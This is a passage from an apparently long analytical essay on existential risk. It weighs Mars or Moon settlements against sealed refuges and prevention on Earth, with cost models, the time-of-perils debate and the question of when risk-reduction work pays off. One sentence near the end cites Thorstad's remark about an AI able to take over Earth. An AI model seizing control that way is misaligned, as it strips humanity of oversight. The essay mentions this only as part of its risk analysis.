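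But adding copies cannot bring the total risk below the risk of a shock that hits every copy. If such a shock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each century, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one within 1,000 centuries. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shocks to become the main danger in practice, and after that more copies bring no further benefit. Some of the shocks might come from the backup system itself, for instance if every settlement relied on the same faulty method of noticing that another had failed. Using several independent methods would deal with that problem, but not with an external event that destroyed everything.

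Extra settlements could add to the risk they all share. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that some technologies could allow a single star system to destroy an entire galactic civilisation. Suppose each settlement has a 10 per cent chance per century of failing alone and a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying all the others. The total risk is about 10 per cent with one settlement, 1 per cent with two, and 0.05 per cent with four, which is the minimum. It then rises, reaching 1 per cent with a hundred settlements. Nobody knows whether such technologies are possible, and the worry hardly applies to a first refuge or a single base on Mars, but it is a reason to doubt that humanity becomes steadily safer as it spreads.

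### Starting from a danger instead of a project

Newberry advises planners to start with one danger and look for the best way to stop it from reaching every part of civilisation at once. Most proposals instead start with a project, such as a Mars base, and then list the dangers it would reduce.

Newberry's exercise is to design the cheapest possible "safe city" for each danger. The city and the outside world should each be able to survive a catastrophe that happens in the other. A city designed to survive pandemics would strictly limit the people and goods that came in. It might get its income from software instead of tourism, and produce its own food. A city designed to survive nuclear war could leave its borders open, but it would need food that didn't depend on sunlight, and good enough relations with other countries that nobody would aim a missile at it. That food supply would also protect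 it after an asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption, so planning for one danger at a time can still produce measures that work against several.

No single city has to survive everything. The city built for pandemics might starve after a nuclear war, and the one built for nuclear war might catch the virus, but humanity gets through both disasters if the survivors of the first have time to resettle before the second. Separate designs are probably much easier to build than one city that could survive any catastrophe. Each city also doesn't have to be very reliable. Newberry compares insects, which have many offspring of which only a few survive, with humans, who have few and look after them. Ten cities that each had an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving a nuclear war would give a 65 per cent chance that at least one did.

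The same method shows why sealed domes are often a poor choice. Most closed ecosystems need sunlight, which a nuclear winter would block, and a seal is unnecessary against many other dangers. One commenter replied that domes might still be useful against engineered diseases, which account for much more of the total risk on Ord's figures than the dangers that block the sun. A planner would also have to find people willing to live in any of these places for decades, and Newberry doubts that a base in Antarctica would attract them as easily as space might.

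### Dangers that nobody has foreseen

Starting from a danger works only for dangers somebody has thought of. Another commenter on Newberry's post considered this a serious gap, because unforeseen dangers may account for much of existential risk.

The Arbital debate page *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony would be a useful way* argues for backups with an analogy to computer servers. Engineers can make one server extremely reliable and convince themselves that it will never fail, but they will probably have missed something, so they run a second one. Beckstead quotes a similar argument by the philosopher Karim Jebari. Safety engineers add barriers that limit damage in many scenarios, including ones they haven't imagined, and a continuously occupied, self-sufficient refuge would be such a barrier against extinction.

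The opposing view on the same page is that Earth-based infrastructure would more easily protect people against every likely catastrophe in which a space colony would be useful. This is a good reply to someone who wants a colony because of asteroids, but it is weaker against the argument from unforeseen dangers because it relies on checking known catastrophes one by one. Many of the Earth-based alternatives are also backups.

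A better reply is that an unforeseen danger may well reach the backup. Humanity has lived through some 200,000 years of natural dangers, so the ones it hasn't noticed are probably rare. New technologies have no such record, and settlers would take them along. Ord also presumes that some undiscovered risks would be correlated between settlements. A backup that works half the time removes 0.83 points of Ord's 3.3 per cent if half of the unforeseen catastrophes would reach it, but only 0.17 if nine-tenths would. Since the formula is linear in c, a fund that can't decide between the two values can use their average, which gives half a point.

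Nobody can estimate c for an unknown danger directly, but a fund can list the systems a backup shares with the rest of civilisation, since an unforeseen catastrophe could reach both through any of them. Newberry recommends classifying dangers by the critical system they damage, such as the air people breathe. An Antarctic base with its own food store still shares its air with everyone else. A Mars settlement makes its own air, but it may run the same software as Earth and take orders from a government there.

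## Compare the backup with the same money spent on Earth

A Mars settlement that shared no software, supplies or government with Earth might be a real backup but still a poor use of money. To judge whether it is worth funding, a fund needs to know what the settlement would cost, how many years it would need to become self-sufficient, and in what share of catastrophes it would save civilisation. The fund also needs to know how much the same money would reduce risk if spent on Earth.

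Let R be the total risk over a century, Y the number of years until the backup is self-sufficient, and u the share of catastrophes in which it would then save civilisation. If every year carries the same risk, the backup removes

R × (1 − Y/100) × u

The middle term is there because a backup is useless in a catastrophe that comes before it is ready.

### A trillion dollars for Mars

Nick D and Rob S report Elon Musk's estimate that a self-sustaining civilisation of a million people on Mars would cost between $100 billion and $10 trillion. Suppose it costs $1 trillion, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and can survive without Earth after 50 years. With Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 and the earlier assumptions about which catastrophes would reach a backup, a backup that works half the time would save civilisation in about 13.5 per cent of catastrophes.

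Suppose $100 billion would pay for ten sealed refuges on Earth, ready in ten years. They would escape a tenth of catastrophes and work in half of those cases. Another $100 billion, spent on prevention, would take five years to take effect and would then remove 6 per cent of the total risk. These figures for Earth are invented.

| Purchase | Cost | Years until ready | Share of risk removed once ready | Risk removed this century |
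|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars settlement | $1,000bn | 50 | 13.5% | 1.13 points |
| Ten refuges on Earth | $100bn | 10 | 5% | 0.75 points |
| Prevention | $100bn | 5 | 6% | 0.95 points |

Prevention reduces risk about eight times as much per dollar as Mars does, but we can't expect ten such programmes to each work as well as the first. If each doubling of spending beyond the first $100 billion removes another 3 per cent of the present risk, a trillion dollars of prevention would remove about 16 per cent of it, or 2.5 percentage points. That is still more than twice the reduction from Mars.

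The result is weak because the ranking changes if the settlement costs less than about $130 billion, near the bottom of Musk's range, or if prevention is less than about 45 per cent as effective as assumed here. Nobody knows prevention's effectiveness that precisely. Finishing the settlement sooner would not alone change the ranking, since even a settlement that was self-sufficient today would remove only 2.25 points.

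It also applies only to the first trillion. Once the world had spent about $300 billion on new prevention, another trillion would remove about one point whether it went to Mars or to more prevention, and beyond that Mars would be better. A settlement can therefore be a reasonable later purchase even if it is a bad first one. This is close to the soundness condition, but it follows from falling returns on Earth and would hold whether risk was high or low. Refuges on Earth should come much earlier. After the first $100 billion of prevention, the next $100 billion would remove about 0.7 points if spent on refuges and about 0.5 if spent on more prevention.

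Fifty years may be far too optimistic. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate that building a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a hundred years. In that case, the settlement would not reduce risk until after this century.

### What the two debaters agreed

Nick D and Rob S wrote their essay for a 2019 contest in "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree about a question research it together and write up the result. They agreed from the start that humanity should build sealed lifeboats, and disagreed only about where to build them.

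To compare settlements of the same size, Nick D and Rob S scaled Musk's estimate down from a million people to 16,000, the population of their 4,000-family refuge on Earth. The Mars settlement would then cost $1.6 billion to $160 billion, and the refuge about $1 billion. They pointed out that Musk's figure covers only transport, so a real settlement would cost more.

Scaling down also understates the cost of Mars because self-sufficiency requires a minimum number of people. A million settlers might be able to make their own medicines and computer chips, but 16,000 probably could not.

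The debaters' own evidence suggests that the figure for Earth is also too low. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a three-acre greenhouse in Arizona, for two years. Over 16 months the oxygen in the air fell from 20.9 to 14.5 per cent because bacteria in the rich soil were using it up. The crew had trouble climbing stairs and doing basic arithmetic, and staff outside had to pump in more oxygen. William Dempster, the project's chief engineer, told the debaters that a structure which also had to supply its own energy and outside conditions would be "orders of magnitude more challenging". The worked example therefore allows $10 billion for each refuge instead of $1 billion.

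They concluded that lifeboats on Earth and in space offer very similar protection. Those in space add a little in certain scenarios, but they cost much more and involve more unknowns. The advocate of space conceded that people should build lifeboats on Earth first. The advocate of Earth then conceded the entire debate, because a government that loses interest can easily close a refuge in Arizona, while bringing thousands of colonists home from Mars would take several years and cost billions of dollars.

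This second concession goes too far. If each refuge on Earth had a 2 per cent chance per year of closing for good, it would be open on average for a little under half of the remaining 90 years, and the benefit of the ten refuges would fall from 0.75 points to about 0.35. Per dollar, that is still three times the benefit of a Mars settlement that never closes. A government can also abandon a colony by cancelling the supply ships, without bringing anyone home, so the expense of a return trip protects the colonists only if voters would refuse to let them die.

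### Cheaper shelters, and the isolation they lack

Refuges look expensive by the usual standards of charity. If a $10 billion refuge holds 16,000 people, each place costs $625,000. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that anyone will ever need it, the cost is about $62 million per life saved. The case for refuges depends on counting the future generations they would allow to exist. Beckstead accepts that the cost per life would be unimpressive, but says the cost per future generation could conceivably be impressive.

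Some shelters would cost much less than a new sealed building. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) describes military nuclear submarines, or vessels derived from them, as very cost-effective refuges. Such submarines can supply energy, oxygen, fresh water and perhaps food for years without help from the surface, and they can withstand nearby nuclear explosions. A research station on a remote island would be another cheap starting point because the buildings already exist, though it would help in only a narrow range of catastrophes. Refuges in space could also save money by sharing missions that governments and companies would fly anyway for science, politics or commerce, which *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* calls "piggybacking".

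In *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, the Oxford Uehiro Centre agrees that refuges on Earth would cost little compared with settling Mars. But Mars has the advantage of natural isolation. The journey acts as a quarantine, the delay in messages limits the spread of dangerous information, and an attacker would need interplanetary weapons. The Centre thinks a habitat on the Moon would have nearly the same advantages. It says that these are "early days" and that it is unclear whether space refuges are the best value for money.

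A refuge on Earth would have to rely on rules to stay isolated. One commenter on the debaters' essay doubted that a refuge would work if residents could come and go freely until someone sealed the doors on the day of the disaster. Another worried about crowds of desperate people outside. Guards and strict quarantine would raise the price and make it harder to find residents.

Antarctica gives some idea of how far we are from building a self-sufficient settlement on Mars. As a commenter on the Oxford post observed, no Antarctic base supports itself economically, let alone makes everything it needs, although Antarctica has air and is far easier to reach than Mars.

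### The strongest case for settling space

Gottlieb relies on the usual argument for backups, that a single disaster is unlikely to strike every independent settlement. He accepts that backups remove only the risk that the settlements don't share.

He also raises the objection about price, that settlement could lower existential risk and still be the wrong way to spend a fixed budget for reducing it. He replies that launches are getting much cheaper. Carrying a kilogram to orbit cost $54,500 on NASA's space shuttle, and SpaceX's target for its Starship rocket is $10. But cheaper launches don't make the trillion-dollar estimate too high, because Musk's range already assumes that SpaceX's plans for cheap transport succeed.

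Gottlieb's other, stronger reply is that much of the money for space would come from people who find it inspiring and would never have paid for pandemic prevention. He also takes up Ord's suggestion that settlement could increase the total people are willing to spend on reducing existential risk.

An earlier paper, Gottlieb's *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), answers the philosopher Ian Stoner, who thinks people should leave Mars alone because settling it would damage an object of great scientific interest. Stoner also doubts that an asteroid would kill everyone. Gottlieb replies that the real alternative to a space programme is a huge series of bunkers with provisions for thousands of years, which makes the choice between the two much closer. Even if Mars turned out to be a poor home, it could supply fuel for journeys to a better one.

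The same paper makes the best argument for starting early. A civilisation that waits until it sees the asteroid won't have time to build a settlement, just as nobody can wait until they are dying to buy health insurance. In the worked example, each ten-year delay loses about 0.23 points of protection this century, a fifth of the total. Waiting ten years would therefore be worthwhile only if it cut the price by more than a fifth. That could easily happen while the technology is immature, and Gottlieb accepts in the 2023 chapter that it might be better to wait until people are wiser and their technology has improved.

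The insurance argument also doesn't compare settling Mars with other ways to reduce risk. Someone who can afford either a smoke alarm or life insurance, but not both, may do better with the smoke alarm. The 2019 paper acknowledges that a full defence would need to weigh the costs and benefits of Mars against those of other work, such as reducing nuclear stockpiles, but doesn't attempt this. In 2023, Gottlieb thought humanity should settle space, though without much confidence.

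### Whether settlers would become enemies

Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, warns that colonising space could raise the probability of annihilation instead of lowering it. In Torres's view, settlers on different worlds would gradually become different species with different cultures and religions. No government could keep the peace among them, so they would live in constant fear of attack. Torres concludes in one paper, quoted by Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), that "every second of delayed colonization [of space] should be seen as immensely desirable".

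Gottlieb examines a broader list of dangers from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Deudney expects settlement to bring more violent wars, weaker control of dangerous technologies, a greater risk of totalitarian rule, divergence into alien species and cultures, and threats nobody has yet imagined. He also fears that people could use asteroid-deflection technology to aim asteroids at Earth.

Gottlieb replies to this last point that deflection systems spread around the solar system could also stop natural asteroids sooner, so we have to weigh the two effects against each other. Ord's figures count against settlement, though. On his estimates, the total existential risk from natural dangers other than pandemics is only 1 in 10,000 this century, so an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of an existential catastrophe caused by a deliberate strike would cancel even a perfect defence against all of them.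 Gottlieb admits that there may be a real problem.

The most detailed reply to Torres is Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). Ćirković accuses Torres of treating a Mars base and a galactic empire as the same thing. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, and Ćirković thinks the consequences Torres fears would require communication delays of thousands of years or more. He adds that new technology would also make people on Earth diverge, and that they could reach their enemies much more easily there.

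Ćirković also sees little reason for war between the stars. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, defenders would have a large advantage, and anyone who wanted resources could take them from billions of undefended stars. Torres mentions weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, but Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy, and would take at least ten million years. He finds it repugnant to treat diversity itself as a danger, since many of history's worst crimes came from attempts to impose uniformity.

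Ćirković is convincing about Mars, but if he is right, Mars is a less independent backup. Gottlieb cites a historical estimate that a government can hold together if messages take no more than about three months each way and an army can arrive within about six. Mars falls within those limits, so Earth could govern it and perhaps prevent a war. But a government on Earth that can keep order on Mars can also impose a tyranny there.

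Settlements around other stars could also endanger Earth. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) is about how a future civilisation could stay on Earth long after the Sun would normally have made it uninhabitable. Harry argues that migrants to another star would be cut off because exchanging messages would take years, so their beliefs and technology would drift away from those on Earth. A few million years later, their descendants might come back with better weapons and take the planet.

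Harry grants that spreading over many stars protects against a single astronomical disaster, but points out that people can predict such disasters but not how a civilisation will develop. Harry concludes that fragmentation is the larger risk, and that a civilisation that chooses to migrate should move together. This comparison leaves out disasters that people cause themselves, which make up nearly all of the total risk in Ord's estimate and which a distant settlement would be most useful for surviving. Moving everyone together would also leave the whole civilisation exposed to a single disaster again.

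The trillion-dollar settlement lowers risk this century by 1.13 percentage points, so a new danger of about 1 in 90 created by the settlement would cancel the benefit. The wars between species that Torres describes are very unlikely to reach that level within a hundred years. Looser rules on Mars for dangerous research might come closer, because a single release of an engineered disease could cause the harm.

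### A careless species on a harsher planet

Stoner also objects that people would carry war and environmental destruction with them to Mars. A commenter on the Oxford Uehiro Centre post similarly wrote that there is no point in changing ships "if the passengers are the core of the issues", so people should first learn to cooperate.

This objection overlooks the benefit of having people in two places. Even if careless settlers failed half the time, their settlement would still halve the risk, as long as it failed independently of Earth. Gottlieb replied to Stoner that a nuclear war could happen on Mars too, but a war on Earth need not start one there. The post's author also replied that a pandemic vaccine doesn't improve cooperation either, and nobody thinks that is a reason not to make one.

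A society can also be good at running a sealed habitat but bad at keeping peace with other countries, because these are different skills. Governments that threaten each other with nuclear missiles still keep submarine crews alive underwater for months.

The objection is stronger as a point about engineering. The crew of Biosphere 2 could get help from outside, while settlers on Mars would have only what was already there. If people can't yet keep a sealed habitat in Arizona healthy for two years, they have little reason to expect one on Mars to last for generations. They can learn by building refuges on Earth, where a mistake need not kill anyone and the refuges would be useful in the meantime. This is a reason to do the easier work first, whatever the level of danger on Earth.

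Some of the writers Gottlieb cites also expect life in a sealed colony to encourage authoritarian rule, because a rebel who damages the air supply can kill everyone. A colony might keep humanity alive under a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe if it spread to whatever the survivors rebuilt.

### Whose money pays for it

Deudney argues that space settlement has large opportunity costs and creates a moral hazard, because people who believe they have a spare planet may take more risks with this one. The Oxford post answers that the money for space comes from a different "account", since people also pay for it out of interest in science, profit and freedom of action.

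In the worked example, the settlement's net benefit depends on what its money would otherwise have funded. If the whole trillion came from investors who would otherwise have built hotels, the settlement would take no money from work against existential risk, and its 1.13 points would be a pure gain. But if governments cancelled $130 billion of planned new prevention to help pay for Mars, the loss on Earth would wipe out the settlement's gain, even though only 13 per cent of its money came from prevention.

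Even if no money were diverted from existing safety work, confidence in a backup could lead governments to neglect that work. If this raised the risk on Earth by about a fourteenth, the settlement would again do no good. There seems to be little evidence about whether this would happen. Space budgets are at least small compared with much other spending. Ćirković reports that obesity costs the United States about 12 times as much each year as its national space programmes.

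A donor whose only aim is to reduce existential risk can't justify their own gift with the argument about separate accounts, because their money is already in the account for existential risk.

### Where the plans stand in late 2026

In early 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX, which has the best-known plan for a second home for humanity, was temporarily shifting its focus from Mars to the Moon, according to *Нова селенавтика*, an article on the Ukrainian financial site Minfin. Ships can leave for Mars only every 26 months, and the journey takes up to six months. They can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days.

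In July, Musk said he hoped to take up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, according to *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026). He admitted that this was a rather outrageous number, given that only about a dozen people have ever been to the Moon. In August, he told investors about plans to build satellite factories there, according to *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, 2026). SpaceX had just reported a $542 million loss from its launch business in its first quarter as a public company.

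Mars remains a later goal. *Elon Musk promises SpaceX connectivity across the solar system* (Mediasat, October 2026) covered a talk in which Michael Nicholls, a SpaceX vice president, said the company would link the Moon to its Starlink satellite network first and Mars afterwards. He wants better coordination in low Earth orbit before either, so that satellites don't collide. China has a programme to build lunar bases with robots that print structures from Moon dust, according to Minfin.

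These are ambitions for bases and factories, and a fund shouldn't count them as backups yet. A factory that makes satellites for customers on Earth will probably depend on Earth for spare parts and income for a long time. Investors are funding Moon projects in the hope of profit, though, which does support the argument about separate accounts.

The move from Mars to the Moon makes a settlement easier to build but probably worse as a backup. The months-long trip to Mars would act as a quarantine, because most infections would cause symptoms before the ship arrived. A ship that reaches the Moon in two days could deliver a virus before any passenger felt ill, so the settlers would have to impose their own quarantine, as they would in a refuge on Earth.

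## Decide what to do first when the future is long

A Mars settlement that needs more than a century to become self-sufficient is worth nothing to a fund that counts only benefits from the next hundred years. If the fund also cares about later centuries, the settlement may be worth a great deal, but only if civilisation on Earth lasts until the settlement can support itself. The fund then has to decide which projects to do first as well as how much to spend on each.

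### Twenty per cent risk in every century

*Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord, 2014) presented a simple model in which reducing existential risk has large but not overwhelming value. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) extended it. The model assumes that every century of human life is equally valuable, that the risk r is the same in every century, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction.

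Let D be the number of further centuries that humanity can expect to complete. It gets through the next one with probability 1 − r, and is then in the same position as before with one century gained. So

D = (1 − r) × (1 + D), which gives D = (1 − r)/r

At 20 per cent risk a century, humanity can expect 0.8/0.2, or 4, further centuries.

| Policy | Expected further centuries |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 |
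| Remove all risk for one century | 5 |
| Halve the risk permanently, starting now | 9 |
| Halve it with a backup that takes one century to build | 8 |
| Halve it with a backup that takes five centuries to build | 5.6 |

Removing all of this century's risk guarantees the first century and leaves the usual four expected centuries after it. Permanently halving the risk gives 0.9/0.1, or 9 expected centuries. A backup that takes a century to build halves the risk only if humanity survives that century, so it gives 0.8 × (1 + 9), or 8. If building takes five centuries, humanity can expect to complete about 2.7 of them and has only a 33 per cent chance of reaching the nine expected afterwards.

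Lasting reductions in risk are worth far more in this model than temporary ones. Permanently cutting risk by one-sixth, from 20 to 16.7 per cent a century, is worth as much as removing all of this century's risk. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could still reduce risk millions of years from now, but at 20 per cent risk a century they wouldn't need to, because humanity is unlikely to survive that long. Halving risk for ten centuries would give about two-thirds of the benefit of halving it permanently.

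### A slow backup depends on the core

Each century of building reduces the backup's expected benefit by a fifth, because there is a one in five chance that nobody will be left to finish it. A fund can reduce this loss by building faster or by making Earth safer in the meantime. If building takes five centuries, halving the risk on Earth during that time raises the chance of surviving to finish the backup from 33 to 59 per cent.

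Suppose reforms on Earth take one century and then halve the risk for good, while a backup takes five centuries and then halves whatever risk remains.

| Order of work | Expected further centuries |
|---|---|
| Backup first, then reforms | 8.6 |
| Reforms first, then backup | 12.7 |
| Both at once | 13.2 |

Working on both at once is best, but it gains only half a century over starting with the reforms on Earth. Starting with the refuge is much worse, because humanity then spends five centuries at the full 20 per cent risk. The reforms should come first here because they are quicker. If the refuge took one century and the reforms took five, the refuge should come first.

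Within a single century, a backup that halves the risk raises the survival probability more when Earth is in greater danger, but counting all future centuries reverses this earlier result. If the backup is ready now, it adds 5 centuries when the risk is 20 per cent a century and 10 centuries when the risk is 10 per cent. Humanity faces the remaining risk again every century, so the backup does more good when that risk is small. This assumes that survivors rebuild what they lost after each catastrophe. The soundness condition is therefore correct that a safer Earth makes a backup more valuable over the long run. But a safer Earth also raises the value of the next halving of risk on Earth by the same amount, so the choice between them still depends on price and speed.

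### One danger, for one century

Thorstad argues that believing existential risk is very high tends to undermine the belief that reducing it is astronomically important, though many people hold both. In the constant-risk model, removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds f centuries to the expected length of the future, whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds half a century, and so does halving a 2 per cent risk. This is because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also makes the future we would save shorter, and the two effects cancel. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler, 2018) quotes Ord's remark that there is "no sweet spot" between high and low risk.

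A fund that works on only one danger achieves even less. If engineered pandemics made up half of the 20 per cent risk, ending them for this century alone would add half a century, since the other dangers would remain and the risk of pandemics would return in the next century. Ending them permanently would add five centuries.

Later centuries might also be better than this one, with more people living better lives. A later version of Thorstad's paper, *High risk, low reward*, supposes that the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. This growth raises the value of reducing risk far more when risk is low. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half as much as the present century if the risk is 20 per cent, but 500 times as much as the present century if it is 0.02 per cent.

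Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that reducing existential risk matters vastly more than causes such as reducing poverty. A fund that has already committed its money to existential risk can accept his argument and keep funding that work. But it should then look much harder for work whose effects last, unless it expects the danger to pass.

### If the danger passes

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations might go through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. If risk is high for a few centuries and then falls to a very low level, getting through this century is worth much more than if risk stayed high, because a long and fairly safe future may follow.

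*High risk, low reward* calculates how many centuries humanity gains if people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. The table shows the results. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent in every later century, the same cut would add only 0.1 centuries.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
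| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(The paper's text gives 160 centuries for a two-century danger followed by 0.1 per cent risk, but its table and formula both give 16.)

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first has a 64 per cent chance of a long life afterwards and should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

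Sittler describes two possibilities. Risk might fall if most of it comes from a few causes, because a civilisation that survives for a thousand centuries has probably dealt with them. But if people keep inventing dangerous technologies, learning to control the old ones will not protect them from the next. If each new technology carried an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 500 of them would be less than 1 per cent.

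Thorstad considers several reasons for optimism and finds none sufficient. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for example by uniting. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so the government of a united world would protect at most twenty times as many people as each of theirs does. It might therefore care twenty times as much about survival, which he thinks is still far too little. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will eventually spend so much on safety that risk falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists blame technology, and it assumes that societies spend their resources in the best possible way.

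One commenter on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thinks very low risk is less far-fetched than Thorstad suggests. Engineers have made aeroplanes and satellites thousands of times less likely to fail, and a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to break than an aeroplane. That is encouraging about known dangers, but engineers learned much of this by studying crashes, which humanity can't do with its own extinction.

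### Would settling space end the time of perils?

Thorstad also doubts that settling space would reduce risk soon enough. It would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up a tiny part of the risk that worries pessimists. He finds it hard to imagine an AI that could take over Earth "but find itself stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements around other stars might have years of warning before a disaster reached them, but people won't build them for many millennia.

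Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that even if most settlements were vulnerable, not all of them would have to be. With enough settlements, humanity could have a long future even if only a minority survived. He also expects distance to reduce war. Bolivia and Bhutan are at peace partly because they have so little to do with each other, and the same might be true of settlements on different planets.

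We can test this reply with the constant-risk model. Ten settlements away from Earth would cut the risk from 20 to about 7 per cent a century if each, like the ten safe cities, had an independent one in ten chance of surviving a catastrophe. If the settlements were ready in one century, humanity could expect 11.5 further centuries instead of 4. If they took five centuries, the figure would be 7.1, and if they took twenty, 4.1.

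Rendall is therefore right that each settlement doesn't have to be very reliable, especially if survivors can resettle lost settlements, as in the metapopulation model. But ten such settlements would not reduce risk as much as Thorstad requires. Reducing it to 0.1 per cent a century would take about fifty, and would work only if no common cause could reach them all. If even one catastrophe in twenty reached them all, the risk would never fall below 1 per cent, however many there were.

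The harder problem is that settling space would take a long time. A commenter called titotal pointed out that if existential risk is high, humanity may be extremely unlikely to survive until it can spread beyond the solar system. Rendall replied that ten settlements within the solar system might be enough, since some would probably cut themselves off. Those could be built sooner, but they would be within reach of the same attackers. His post makes a good case that settling space could eventually lower the risk, but a weaker case that it could do so soon.

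Rendall doesn't claim to have shown that people should settle space, and he accepts that doing so might create worse dangers. He also objects that Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a serious omission for anyone who expects AI to be both the main risk and a possible source of safety.

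### When nobody knows how risk will change

The fund doesn't have to be sure that a time of perils will end. If there is a one in ten chance that risk will fall to 0.01 per cent after two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries on average, even if it would be worth almost nothing otherwise. Thorstad conceded in a forum comment that a much smaller chance, such as one in a million, can still make reducing risk astronomically valuable on many assumptions. He described his approach as "shedding zeroes" from such estimates, not necessarily refuting them in one go. Ord has also moved beyond the simple model, writing in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that preventing a near-term catastrophe can have a value proportional to humanity's whole long-term potential.

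A commenter on *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* suggests treating the risk of extinction per century as constant but unknown, with every rate between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely at first. The chance of extinction in the first century is then one-half. If humanity survives that century, the estimate for the next falls to one-third, then to one-quarter after another. It keeps falling because each century survived is evidence that the true risk is low.

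The chance that the risk is very low makes a long future much more likely, but it doesn't make temporary work more valuable. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent in every century. Humanity can expect about 500 further centuries on average, but removing this century's risk would add only one century in either case. Halving the risk permanently would add 5 centuries in the first case and 1,000 in the second, or about 500 on average.

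A fund that expects a short time of perils should therefore start with work that helps humanity survive the next century or two, which usually means work on Earth. A backup that took five centuries to build would be finished after the danger had passed. If the fund expects risk to stay the same, it should prefer lasting improvements. A slow backup is then worth considering, as long as people also protect Earth while they build it.

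### Dangers that only people alive now can address

The fund also has to choose between dangers that may come soon and dangers that will probably come later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues for starting with the early ones, other things being equal. People who start work twenty years from now can still help with a danger that arrives in fifty years, but not with one that arrives in ten.

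With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total that a problem will receive before people need the solution. If a danger due within ten years will receive $100 million and a later one $1 billion, the next dollar does ten times as much against the early danger. Even if the early danger is only a fifth as likely as the later one, the next dollar is still twice as valuable when spent on the early danger.

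Cotton-Barratt applied this to AI by comparing safety work for the case where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015 with work for the case where it arrives in the following 50 years. He collected rough estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

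A second model gives the opposite result. It assumes that work done now attracts more work later, so that both fields keep growing at a steady rate. Each extra hour then does more for a problem that has received less work so far, and the early case had received about a third as much as the later one. The value of early-case work relative to later-case work is therefore 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the models and recommended separate efforts aimed at each case.

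These estimates are eleven years old. Anyone who thinks the early period has become as likely as the later one would get ratios of 15 and 3, and both models would favour early work. Cotton-Barratt also noted that people might neglect early work because someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1 per cent chance will very probably look foolish afterwards, even if they were right to prepare.

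### Work that gains from waiting, and work that can't wait

Ord gives more weight to waiting. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he wrote that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may later find that another approach, or another danger, was more important. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

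Some work is better done early. Finding out that a field is moving in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. People who train early have more years to use their skills. The effects of recruitment can also grow over time, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early might produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended a decade of such preparation before most of the specific research. He also suggested that the 22nd century might well hold more existential risk than the 21st. But his timetable for AI assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, and about a third to a half of that time has now passed.

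He also described work that has to happen in stages, just as builders can't put up a skyscraper's second floor before its first. More money doesn't remove this delay. For example, people had to live inside Biosphere 2 for 16 months to learn how far its oxygen would fall. Work on a refuge that needs several such trials has to start long before anybody will need the refuge. Ord was less certain about this effect than about the others, because examples from business involved delays of only a couple of years. Sealed habitats may be an exception, since some of their faults take years to appear.

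EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* recommends a mixture of near-term and long-term work. The right mixture depends on the danger. Asteroid risk is about the same in every decade, so delaying work on it leaves people unprotected from the start. Climate change will probably do most of its damage later. If it does great harm in the next decade, the cause is likely to be an unforeseen feedback rather than gradual warming, and preparing for that requires different work. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that because nobody knows when AI will transform the world, people should plan their combined portfolio of work around that uncertainty.

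### First in time, or most of the money

People who say the main risk should come "first" may mean that it should get money soonest or that it should get the most money, and these can be different.

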